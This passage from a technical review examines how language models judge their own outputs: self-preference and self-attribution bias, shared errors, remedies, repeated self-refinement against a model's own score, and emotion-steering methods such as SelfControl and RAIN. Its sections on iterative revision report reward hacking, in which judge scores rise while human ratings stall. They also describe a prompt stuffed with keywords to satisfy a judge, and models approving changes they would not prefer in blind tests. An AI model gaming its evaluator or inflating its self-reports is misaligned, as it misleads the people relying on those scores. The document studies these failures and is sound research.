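Six of the ten judges raised the scores of choices labelled as their own and lowered the scores of choices labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the former, and GPT-5.5 did only the latter. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

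The two sets of results are closer than they look. A shift of 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale is about 7% of the range, and 0.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale is about 2%. The half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues treated as small are 5% of their scale. Explicit labels therefore seem to have a small effect, which a large experiment with matched pairs can detect, while placing a model's own text in its own turn can have a much larger one. The tasks may also matter, because a judge can be swayed more easily about the originality of a story than about a security flaw.

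### Shared errors

A comment on an online summary of the paper by Panickssery and colleagues points out that a model judging whether an answer is correct in effect answers the question again and compares the two answers. If the same model wrote the original answer, the two are more likely to match, whether they are right or wrong, even in a new conversation with the author hidden.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models overlook their own mistakes, but its main result concerns errors that Tsui inserted rather than ones the model made. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" came with "The answer is 3." The model corrected the wrong answer when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when it was in the model's own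 reply.

Tsui defines the blind spot as the relative loss of accuracy when an error is in the model's own reply rather than in the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases with the error in the user's message but only 28.4% with the error in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28.4/80, or 64.5%. The average blind spot was also 64.5% for 14 models without special training in long reasoning. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or did better with errors in their own replies. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since self-correction is very rare in ordinary training examples but very common in those for reasoning models.

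These models can clearly recognise that 1 + 1 isn't 3, so shared errors don't explain the blind spot. It resembles self-attribution bias, except that nobody asked the model to check its reply. Failing to volunteer a correction is different from giving a wrong verdict when asked, and in steering the program always prompts the model for a verdict.

A second experiment by Tsui bears directly on shared errors. It took real mistakes that models had made in mathematics and factual answers, and showed them to the same models in the user's message. Even though the conversation didn't present the mistakes as their own, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may still have had the knowledge to correct the rest and failed to use it.

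The test on GPT-5's patches suggests the opposite, because the AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context leaves almost no room for shared errors. The results differ partly because Tsui's models had to arrive at the right answer, while the judge of a patch only had to rate bad patches below good ones, and a model can rate an answer low without being able to fix it. GPT-5 is also much stronger than most of the models in Tsui's tests. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because Pombal and colleagues found GPT-5 far too lenient towards its own failing programs on LiveCodeBench. The number of shared errors seems to depend heavily on the task, so a developer has to measure it for the guideline in question.

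Different models can share errors too. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a measure called CAPA, which compares two models' mistakes after allowing for agreement by chance. Judges tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were also too lenient towards other models in their own family, such as a smaller version of the same model, even on criteria that a program could check.

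Some of the evidence for family favouritism is weak. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 12B and 27B overrated the smaller Gemma 3 4B by 3.1 and 4.4 points, which Pombal and colleagues read as a family effect. But four of the five Llama and Qwen judges overrated the same model by 3.2 to 4.9 points, so something in its answers must have raised the scores from judges of several families. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models judge stories and found only a slight preference for those from the same family. A story has no correct answer for two models to get wrong in the same way, so this result fits the view that models favour others in their family mainly because they make similar mistakes.

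### Whether SelfControl avoids these biases

In their paper on SelfControl, Cai and colleagues list position bias (preferring an option because of its place in the order), sycophancy and what they call distribution bias as pitfalls of self-evaluation. They cite Panickssery and colleagues for distribution bias. They write that such issues "generally do not apply to our method", since it only reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

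SelfControl avoids position bias between replies because it scores one reply at a time. It also largely avoids the effects of self-preference, because all the candidates come from the same model and adding the same bonus to every score wouldn't change their order.

Self-attribution bias could affect SelfControl's scores. Its question follows the model's own reply in the same conversation, the arrangement in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias. The candy-store question also calls the text "your response", an explicit label like those Chae and colleagues tested. Reading probabilities instead of a written verdict doesn't prevent the bias, because the verdict comes from the same probabilities. If the format raises the scores of unhappy replies more than those of happy ones, as it did for failing patches compared with passing ones, the scores will separate the two kinds of reply less well.

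SelfControl's format suggests that it has this bias, but Khullar and colleagues didn't test it. Their judges, unlike SelfControl's, wrote out ratings, and their tasks concerned code and risk, while SelfControl's examples mostly concern tone. A developer could test for the bias directly with little effort by scoring a few hundred replies twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new one that calls the text "a reply", and comparing both sets of scores with human ratings.

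If the test revealed a bias, SelfControl could only partly avoid it. The program could score each new reply in a fresh context, since scoring needs only the text. But the gradient has to run from the verdict back to the prompt's hidden states, so the question must follow the prompt and reply in the same conversation. Using a fresh context only for scoring may be an acceptable compromise, because the toxicity test with random vectors suggests that accepting and rejecting replies contributes more than the direction of the push. Shared errors would remain even with a fresh context.

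### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to have the model judge the text in a fresh context. In the patch experiment, this raised AUROC from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99. It takes some extra computing time, because the model has to process the text again instead of reusing computation from the original conversation. The new prompt should also not say who wrote the text. The P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues is close to this format, since it repeats the question and calls the model's answer a "proposed answer".

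Using another model as the judge can reduce all three effects. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even in the formats that misled GPT-5. A second model can help with shared errors even if it is no more capable than the first. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, each repeats its own answers when asked again, and they make the same mistake on four questions. If the judge accepts any answer that matches its own, a model judging itself accepts all 20 of its wrong answers, while the other model accepts only four of them.

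| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| The second model | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 94% |

The generator accepts everything it wrote, so its verdict is useless. The second model catches 16 of the 20 mistakes but also rejects 16 right answers, because it gets those questions wrong itself. If the two models made the same 20 mistakes, the second would be as useless as the first, so another model from the same family may be a poor judge.

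Several judges can also vote. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges from different families. The panel was at least as accurate as each of its members and less biased, but some bias remained. Including accurate judges helped more than including judges from many families. Dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference further, although a steering program can't drop a guideline just because it is hard to judge.

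Judging answers on one criterion at a time may help when no second model is available. Yang and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most criteria won. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in models that had shown a strong bias.

Tsui found that just adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With Qwen3-14B in non-reasoning mode, the share of correct final answers rose from 12% to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached in reasoning mode. But every item in the benchmark contained an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

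Changing a model's hidden states can also help it correct its own errors. Tsui computed the average difference between the hidden states for errors in the model's own reply and those for the same errors in the user's message. Subtracting this difference while the model processed its own error made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B correct themselves more often. A difference computed on one set of problems also worked on others. Subtracting it too strongly reversed some of the gain. On one set of simple questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 49% to 27% when Tsui increased the strength from 3 to 5.

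*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar edit to self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B chose between its own summary of a news article and one by GPT-3.5, while three other models decided which was better. The researchers then added a fixed vector to Llama's hidden states and counted how many of its votes changed. They computed the vector either by averaging differences between biased and unbiased examples or by optimisation, and tested each version with each summary's source shown and with it hidden. For comparison, they also trained the model on examples of good and bad votes.

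| Remedy | Unwarranted votes for itself that changed | Warranted votes for itself that changed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged edit, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged edit, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised edit, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised edit, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

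Three of the four edits changed 97% of the unwarranted votes, whereas a reminder about self-preference in the prompt changed none. But the edits also changed many justified votes. Suppose the judge had voted for itself 100 times and half of those votes were unwarranted. The averaged edit with the authors shown would correct about 48 votes and wrongly reverse about 46, which is hardly better than always voting for the other model. The optimised edit with the authors hidden would correct about 48 and wrongly reverse about 23, but it also reversed half of the judge's correct votes for GPT-3.5. Further training corrected only half of the unwarranted votes but did far less damage to the justified ones. It also changes the model's weights, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants a training-free method.

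## Experiments that revise repeatedly against the model's own score

A lenient verdict does limited harm if a program uses it once. In Self-Refine and SelfControl, however, each round starts from the previous round's output, and the program may keep revising as long as the judge approves. The harm then depends on whether the gap between the model's own score and an external check widens from round to round.

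Suppose a model rates its essay 7 out of 10 and human readers rate it 6. After five rounds of revision, the model's rating is 9 and the readers' is still 6, so the gap has grown from 1 point to 3. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* suggests subtracting the starting gap from the final one, to separate the effect of the revisions from the model's initial overrating. It also advises reporting both scores, because the gap can widen even when the text improves. For example, if the readers' rating had risen to 7, the gap would still have grown from 1 point to 2.

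### Self-bias over ten rounds

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the output's true quality. They tested six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, on translating into English from four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, writing a text that included about 30 given concepts, and solving competition mathematics problems. In each round the model criticised its output and rewrote it, and the program kept the new version only if the model gave it a higher score.

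A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error cost one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. An automatic comparison with a reference translation usually stood in for human ratings, but a graduate student also rated 50 of each model's translations from Yoruba before and after ten rounds. These are the resulting figures for self-bias:

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
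|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student's ratings showed no measurable improvement, so the bias grew because the models' own scores rose. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but its scores started close to the maximum of 25.

One source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation at −11. After two rewrites, the translation still referred to the rats. GPT-4 had mainly replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated". It now scored the translation at 0, while the human score was still −11.

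An automatic measure of fluency rose over the rounds, so the judge may have been giving smoother English higher scores. There were also some real gains on the concept task, where GPT-3.5 included every concept in about 2% of its first texts and 20% by the fifth round. But its own estimate rose much faster, and real progress then levelled off.

Some of the growth in self-bias comes from the rule for accepting rewrites. The program never accepts a rewrite with a lower score, so random variation in the scores can only push the recorded score up. Xu and colleagues ran a test without rewriting, in which a model wrote several translations and kept the one it scored highest. LLaMA-2 7B's self-bias was 8.8 with one translation, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. Selection alone can therefore produce as much self-bias as ten rounds of revision did.

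### Essays rated by people

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its faults instead of doing the task better. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays from college applications. One model played both author and judge. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and gave advice, the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people then rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

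With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the judge's scores and the human ratings both kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after one round or eventually declined. GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and the human ratings of its essays were rising towards the end.

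The inflation seems to depend more on the conversation, as self-attribution bias does, than on shortcuts shared by author and judge. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each essay again without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. They suggest that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but this should have inflated the scores in both formats. A judge that can see its advice being followed may also treat that as evidence that the essay has improved.

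They then varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The scores diverged when both saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With only 23 essays in each setting, this is weak evidence that unequal histories prevent the divergence, and it isn't clear why they would.

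### Tests on newer models

In Stroganov (2026), *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, six models revised their own system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Each model could draft a new prompt, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare itself finished. In some runs, the model had to create a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant.

Stroganov later audited a sample of the changes from those runs. The program took a question the model had used in testing and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. A preference counted only if the model chose the same answer when the order was swapped.

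| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o revised its prompt about 100 times in one run and described one set of changed adjectives as a "remarkable evolution". None of its sampled changes made a difference the blind judge could detect. GPT-5.1's changes did more harm than good. Its prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers from the earlier prompt.

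Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its drafts across all its runs and always stopped by itself, while GPT-4o rejected 4%. However, most of the two Claude models' wins came from the first prompt they wrote. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two made no distinguishable difference.

The auditor was the same model, so these results can't reveal errors that the model makes in both roles. They do show that models from 2025 can approve a long series of changes that they wouldn't prefer in a blind comparison. No people rated the answers, so the results don't show how far such a model's scores would drift from human ratings.

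### Drift without a biased judge

A model's score can also differ from its actual performance when every individual verdict is correct. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own task instructions. In each round the model proposed four versions, and the program kept the best if it beat the current one on a set of questions with known answers. The score depended partly on which questions happened to be in the set, even though it involved no self-assessment.

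When the program scored rewrites on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, so the program had many chances to accept one that scored higher only by luck. Stricter acceptance rules didn't give better final results than keeping whatever scored higher. Chance also affects the scores a model gives itself, and the model's systematic errors would remain even with thousands of questions.

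A different kind of acceptance rule can limit how far selection goes. The method of Faria and Smith picks a random point in a reply, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, e^((new score − old score)/β) × old length / new length)

Here β sets how much the score counts. If β is 0.1 and the lengths are equal, a version that scores 0.1 lower still has a 37% chance of acceptance, so the score can fall as well as rise. On school mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest score eventually gave worse results as computation increased, but this method didn't. However, the scores came from separately trained reward models. A self-assessment with larger errors might need a much larger β.

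### When the hidden states change as well

Rewriting a text can raise the judge's score only by changing what the judge reads. Altering the hidden states can also change how the judge reads it. The following invented scores for the candy-store replies separate the two effects:

| | First reply | Reply after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Judged with the original states | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Judged with the altered states | – | 0.80 |

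A program that judges the new reply with the altered states records a gain of 0.60. Of this, 0.10 comes from the better wording and 0.50 from the judge becoming more likely to answer "Yes". SelfControl's gradient targets the second effect, since it is computed with the reply held fixed. The changes to the states also add up over the rounds, so the score could keep rising after the replies had stopped improving.

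Scoring the text with the unmodified model would expose this, and SelfControl's pseudo-code appears to do so. But the equations by Cai and colleagues define the score under the altered states, including the score used to pick the best of several replies. A developer who followed the equations would have to add a check with the unmodified model.

The filter for the prefix version's training data includes this check, but Cai and colleagues don't say how many results it rejected, which would indicate how often a push failed to improve the text. They also had GPT-3.5 rate the emotion in replies from successive rounds, but the table of ratings omits the suffix scores, so readers can't tell whether the two diverged. Stroganov ran a similar check for prompts by having each model judge the answers without any of the prompts it had written. The results were in the same direction as those of the main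 audit.

Even the unmodified model can approve a text for the wrong reasons, and only an external check can catch this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that revised a prompt to satisfy a judge of written explanations. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the revised prompt put a standard preamble full of them before every explanation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no gain in the system's precision in identifying defects.

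### When repetition helps

Early rounds of revision generally help most. *GIER* (2025) tests self-revision on a task where the model checks scientific claims and has to find the sentences that support its verdict. The share of relevant sentences it found rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds, rose by 0.1% in the fourth, and fell by 0.9% in the fifth. On questions about privacy policies, this share kept rising, but the model also selected more and more irrelevant sentences.

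Revision also works better when the faults are visible in the text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 50 research abstracts for ten rounds without changing their technical content. When the model always chose the most probable token, the first edit changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. An outside judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared three versions each of ten abstracts and preferred the final version every time.

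The judge rated scientific style at 3.5 out of 5 for the originals, 4.1 after one round and 5.0 after ten. The second increase is surprisingly large, since most abstracts had nearly stopped changing after a round or two. The judge saw the versions side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences in its ratings. GPT-5.5 also had no score to maximise, so the experiment provides little evidence about loops that do.

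Refinement can also improve content. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), several outside models rated research ideas without information about how each was produced. Refined ideas averaged 6.87 on a 9-point scale, against 5.31 for ideas that were left unchanged or only reranked.

Revision seems to help much less when judgements have no clear standard. In Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, five models guessed the star rating that went with a film review, then saw their guess and could revise it. Their squared error rose by between 5% and 29%. When human annotators did the same task, their error fell by 18% on average. The annotators had no outside information either, which counts against Tao and colleagues' argument that revision fails without it. The three best annotators started with about the same error as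 the best model and reduced it by 25%, so the difference isn't explained by people having more room to improve.

Outside information helps if the model can use it. Xu and colleagues replaced self-feedback with a tool that compared each translation with the reference and reported where the errors were and how serious they were, but not how to fix them. Translations then improved over five rounds, and the earlier error about the mice was corrected. Developers usually won't have a reference translation, though. In *FinLFQA* (2025), which tests long answers to financial questions, self-feedback made every model's results worse. Feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model helped a model with 3 billion parameters but not one with 1 billion.

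### Stopping rules and outside checks

The simplest precaution is to revise only the responses that need it. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) recommends refining a response only when its estimated quality falls below a usable level. But if the same lenient judge makes that estimate, the program will skip some of the responses that most need work.

Models are unreliable at deciding when to stop revising. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models stopped after three or four rounds with their answers still inadequate, and even the best model passed fewer than 32% of the tests after five rounds. Models that revised for longer didn't necessarily do better.

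Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when the edits become small. In their experiment, they counted an abstract as settled once two successive edits each changed less than 2% of the text and changed its length by less than 3%. This rule would have ended Grok-4's runs in Stroganov's experiment, where one late revision only added the words "health literacy" to a list. It wouldn't have stopped GPT-4o, which typically replaced about 30% of the prompt's distinct words each round with no detectable effect on its answers.

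A program can also weigh the expected gain in score against the resources another round would use, as *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) proposes. This calculation assumes the score is accurate. If the score is inflated, the program may run rounds that raise the score without improving the output, or stop early because a poor output already appears perfect.

An external check on a sample of outputs after each round avoids these problems. The program can stop when the external score levels off, regardless of the model's own score, and return to the best earlier version. If another model does the checking, a developer should first compare its judgements with human ones on new material. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels on 80% of the cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026),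 a study of models trained against a judge, finds that errors that fool one judge can also fool judges from other model families.

Choosing a version by its external score biases that score upward too, for the reason Hu and Tang describe. They removed the average bias by testing the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection. A single estimate from this test was still off by about 6 percentage points, so a developer who wants to confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points needs a much larger set of questions.

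## Steering experiments on emotional tone

Two groups have tested whether a model's self-assessment can steer its emotional tone. Cai and colleagues used SelfControl to reduce five emotions in chat replies, with small and uneven gains. Li and colleagues found large gains when they used RAIN to make film reviews more positive.

### SelfControl on five emotions

Cai and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat on short descriptions of situations, such as finding a favourite office mug left dirty. They used 100 test prompts for each of five emotions and always aimed to reduce that emotion in the reply. GPT-3.5-turbo rated how strongly each reply expressed the emotion, from 0 to 5.

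| Method | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Surprise | Disgust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.56 | 3.26 | 4.60 | 3.16 | 2.69 | 3.05 |
| System prompt | 1.14 | 2.52 | 1.73 | 2.92 | 2.21 | 2.10 |
| SelfControl | 1.35 | 2.90 | 3.99 | 3.14 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| SelfControl, prefix version | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.11 | 2.46 | 2.19 | 2.40 |

SelfControl reduced anger, fear and happiness, left surprise almost unchanged and slightly increased disgust. With 100 replies per emotion, a difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. The system prompt, which tells the model how to respond, produced lower scores than SelfControl for all five emotions. The gap was largest for happiness, which fell to 1.73 with the system prompt but only to 3.99 with SelfControl. The prefix version of SelfControl produced lower scores than the system prompt for every emotion except happiness, though only by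 0.05 for anger and 0.02 for disgust.

The paper's abstract claims gains of 4% to 10% in controlling emotional tone. The closest results are for anger and surprise, where the prefix version beat the best alternative by 4% and 9%. It led by 1% on disgust. On fear it scored 5% worse than the Contrast Vector, one of the two other methods that modify hidden states, and on happiness its score was more than twice that of the system prompt. SelfControl itself didn't have the best score on any emotion.

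Self-assessment may explain little of even the prefix version's lead. Its trainable prefix starts as a neutral prompt, "You are an assistant". When Cai and colleagues gave the comparison methods the same prompt, in an appendix, the Reading Vector's average score fell from 2.42 to 1.50 and the Contrast Vector's from 2.60 to 2.00. Both beat the prefix version's 2.40 (lower is better), and the Reading Vector with this prompt did better than the prefix version on every emotion.

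Neither table gives results for the neutral prompt alone, so its effect on the prefix version is uncertain. The prompt improved the other two methods by 0.6 and 0.9 points, and the prefix version's average is only 0.43 points better than SelfControl's, so the prompt could account for that whole difference. It may help because a model that takes the role of an assistant is less likely to reply as the person whose mug is dirty.

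### Pushing the same emotion up and down

The appendix also reports attempts to push each emotion in both directions, using the training prompts. These are GPT-3.5's ratings after the first and third rounds:

| Emotion | Aim: less, round 1 | Aim: less, round 3 | Aim: more, round 1 | Aim: more, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.02 | 1.65 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| Fear | 3.54 | 3.35 | 3.58 | 3.60 |
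| Happiness | 4.54 | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.49 |
| Surprise | 3.87 | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.77 |
| Disgust | 3.58 | 3.21 | 3.62 | 3.71 |

Attempts to increase an emotion had almost no effect, and in three of the five cases the score fell. Happiness was already close to the maximum of 5, but anger started at about 2 and had plenty of room to rise.

The gap between the two aims after round 3 measures control better than either change alone, because any side effect of disturbing the hidden states should affect both. The gap was 0.50 for disgust, 0.35 for anger and 0.25 for fear, but only 0.03 for happiness and surprise. Pushing towards calm and pushing towards surprise both made the replies slightly less surprised, so the direction of the push seems to have mattered little, as in the toxicity test with random vectors. These figures need some caution because the table's Contrast Vector column repeats the Reading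 Vector's scores from the main test, apparently through a labelling error.

Either few steps passed SelfControl's test, or the suffix scores rose without a matching change in GPT-3.5's ratings.

### Replies that change the subject

GPT-3.5 scored each reply without seeing the prompt, so a reply could score well while ignoring the situation. SelfControl's replies often do this in the 15 examples that Cai and colleagues print. In response to the dirty mug, the steered model writes "Great!" and explains how to look for a lost mug. When a dam may be about to burst, it welcomes the user to an elite military unit. Asked to respond to mastering a yoga pose, it produces what looks like a multiple-choice question about an interrupted class. Other replies are sensible, such as a list of ways to find out what an old password is for. The examples don't show how common either kind of reply is overall.

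The method may encourage these changes of subject. SelfControl alters the hidden states of the prompt, which carry the model's representation of the situation, so it could make a reply less fearful by making that situation less frightening. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) similarly suggests that emotion directions in general may be proxies that capture only the part of a situation that people describe in emotional language. If so, steering against fear may also weaken the model's representation of the bursting dam.

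### "Are you sad?" and "Is the reply sad?"

To make replies less happy, Cai and colleagues asked the model "Are you sad?" and offered the answers "Yes, I am sad" and "No, I am happy". The other questions had the same form. For anger, the model chose between peaceful and angry, and for disgust, between satisfied and disgusted. A matter-of-fact reply fits neither answer. The questions are also about the model, whereas GPT-3.5 rated the text.

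A model's report of its feelings can differ from the tone of its reply for ordinary reasons. A reply may comfort a sad user in a cheerful voice, or tell a sad story that has nothing to do with the narrator. Chat models also learn standard answers to questions about their feelings, so a model may give the same answer after a gloomy reply as after a happy one.

A model also may not have a stored mood to look up. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged its hidden states over each emotion's stories to find a direction for that emotion. These directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, and none kept a lasting record of the assistant's own emotion. When asked about its emotion, the model can still draw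 on earlier tokens, but the question itself affects what is relevant. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, so the word "you" can change which emotion the answer depends on.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured how closely a model's answer follows its previous reply. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. After each turn, they asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9. They calculated the rating from the probabilities of the ten digits, much as SelfControl uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They also trained a probe to read happiness from the hidden states, and did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity.

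The probes picked up the tone of the text reasonably well. When the researchers told a model to write as happily or as sadly as possible, the happier replies got higher probe scores. The models' ratings were much less informative. Even where the ratings had a significant positive relationship with the probe's reading of the reply, that reading explained only 2% of their variation on average. A probe reading taken just as the model began to answer the rating question explained 13.6%.

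Asking for a rating changed the state the rating was meant to measure, shifting the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the reply shifted them just as much. The rating was more closely related to the matching probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and trait. Models also rated themselves and the user similarly, and larger models were no better at tracking their earlier replies.

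The model's judgement of tone could still be useful despite these results. Many of the conversations were about everyday tasks, and a model that can't rank similar replies may still separate "Oh no!" from "How exciting". Pushing the hidden states along a probe's direction also moved the average rating in the expected direction for all four traits, by 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the ratings do depend on some emotional information. But if the answer depends mainly on the state after the question, following SelfControl's gradient may make "Yes" more likely without making the reply much sadder, which would be consistent with SelfControl's weak results.

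*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) added directions for pain, sadness and fear to the hidden states of three models while they answered neutral questions. The models then had to say what had changed, choosing from the three emotions, a non-emotional change or nothing. Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness in the hidden states with at least 98% accuracy, and an unsteered model could recognise the injected emotion from the altered answers.

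This resembles SelfControl, which also changes hidden states and asks the model about itself. The results for sadness and fear were less clear. In a version where the direction stayed active during the question, the models attributed these emotions to themselves more often than to a neutral passage in 6 of 20 cases, by 2 to 30 percentage points. The 7B and 8B models had information about the injected state but didn't use it without training. With small add-ons that Ferrara trained, they reported the state correctly on every new task.

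Self-reports respond to strong cues in the conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly reversed the effect. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models' reports of their feelings agree better with their choices. This is compatible with Martorell and Bianchi's finding that size made no difference, because a model's reports can agree with its choices without matching the tone of its last reply.

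Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rated its own sentiment very consistently across interviews, but often remarked that it might be answering positively only because of its training. A trained answer would be just as consistent. The framing of a question can matter too. The LessWrong post *fable and mythos model welfare* describes a test of the earlier Mythos 5 in which emotion probes showed more joy and less fear when the question began by introducing Anthropic's welfare team.

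Rerunning SelfControl's emotion experiment with "Is the response sad?" instead of "Are you sad?" would show how much of its weak result comes from the wording.

### RAIN on film reviews

Li and colleagues gave three models the opening words of IMDB film reviews and used RAIN to search for positive continuations. The last column shows how much the odds of a positive review rose.

| Model | Positive reviews, ordinary generation | Positive reviews, RAIN | Increase in odds |
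|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 62.1% | 82.1% | 2.8 times |
| Alpaca 7B | 72.5% | 94.4% | 6.4 times |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.4% | 89.1% | 4.5 times |

When the same method steered LLaMA 7B towards harmless replies, the odds of a harmless reply rose by a factor of only 1.25. A better judge generally raises the odds more, so this suggests that LLaMA 7B judges sentiment much better than harmfulness, though RAIN's search makes the comparison rough. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA 7B trained further on instructions or conversations, which may have made them better judges.

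Two omissions make the experiment's results harder to interpret. The paper's description of its metrics says that GPT-4 rated harmfulness, but not what classified the reviews as positive. The experiment also doesn't compare SelfControl with a prompt that simply asks for a positive review, even though direct instructions beat SelfControl on every emotion tested. LLaMA 7B might not follow such a prompt reliably because it wasn't trained to follow instructions, but Alpaca and Vicuna probably would.

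### Why sentiment may be the easiest case

Much of the evidence for sentiment is in the choice of words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers whatever its context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a story was enough to identify the emotion, even when the story never named it. A weak judge can therefore identify sentiment fairly well by recognising vocabulary. A successful emotion probe may also be detecting vocabulary, although Sofroniew and colleagues found that their directions also responded to changes in the amount of a painkiller someone had taken, when the wording was otherwise almost unchanged.

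Shared errors are probably also less common. A model usually writes a gloomy review because the opening suggests one, but it can still recognise the review as gloomy. The sentiment is often clear after a sentence or two, so RAIN can abandon a negative beginning early. More than a quarter of each model's ordinary reviews weren't positive, which left room for improvement.

This advantage may apply only to telling positive from negative. Judging the degree of an emotion is harder. When Tao and colleagues had models guess the star ratings of film reviews and then reconsider, their guesses became less accurate. Sarcasm and polite hostility are also difficult, because the wording suggests the opposite of the intended tone.

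The same reliance on vocabulary limits what automatic scoring can show. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), a steered reply counts as a success if a classifier scores the target emotion above 0.5. A reply full of angry words could pass without sounding like an angry person, and a judge that relied on vocabulary in the same way would steer the model towards such replies. An average rating from GPT-3.5 also doesn't show whether readers would notice or welcome a drop of 0.2 points. To find out, researchers could show people each prompt with two unlabelled replies, one from SelfControl and one from a plain system prompt, and ask which is calmer and which responds better to the situation.

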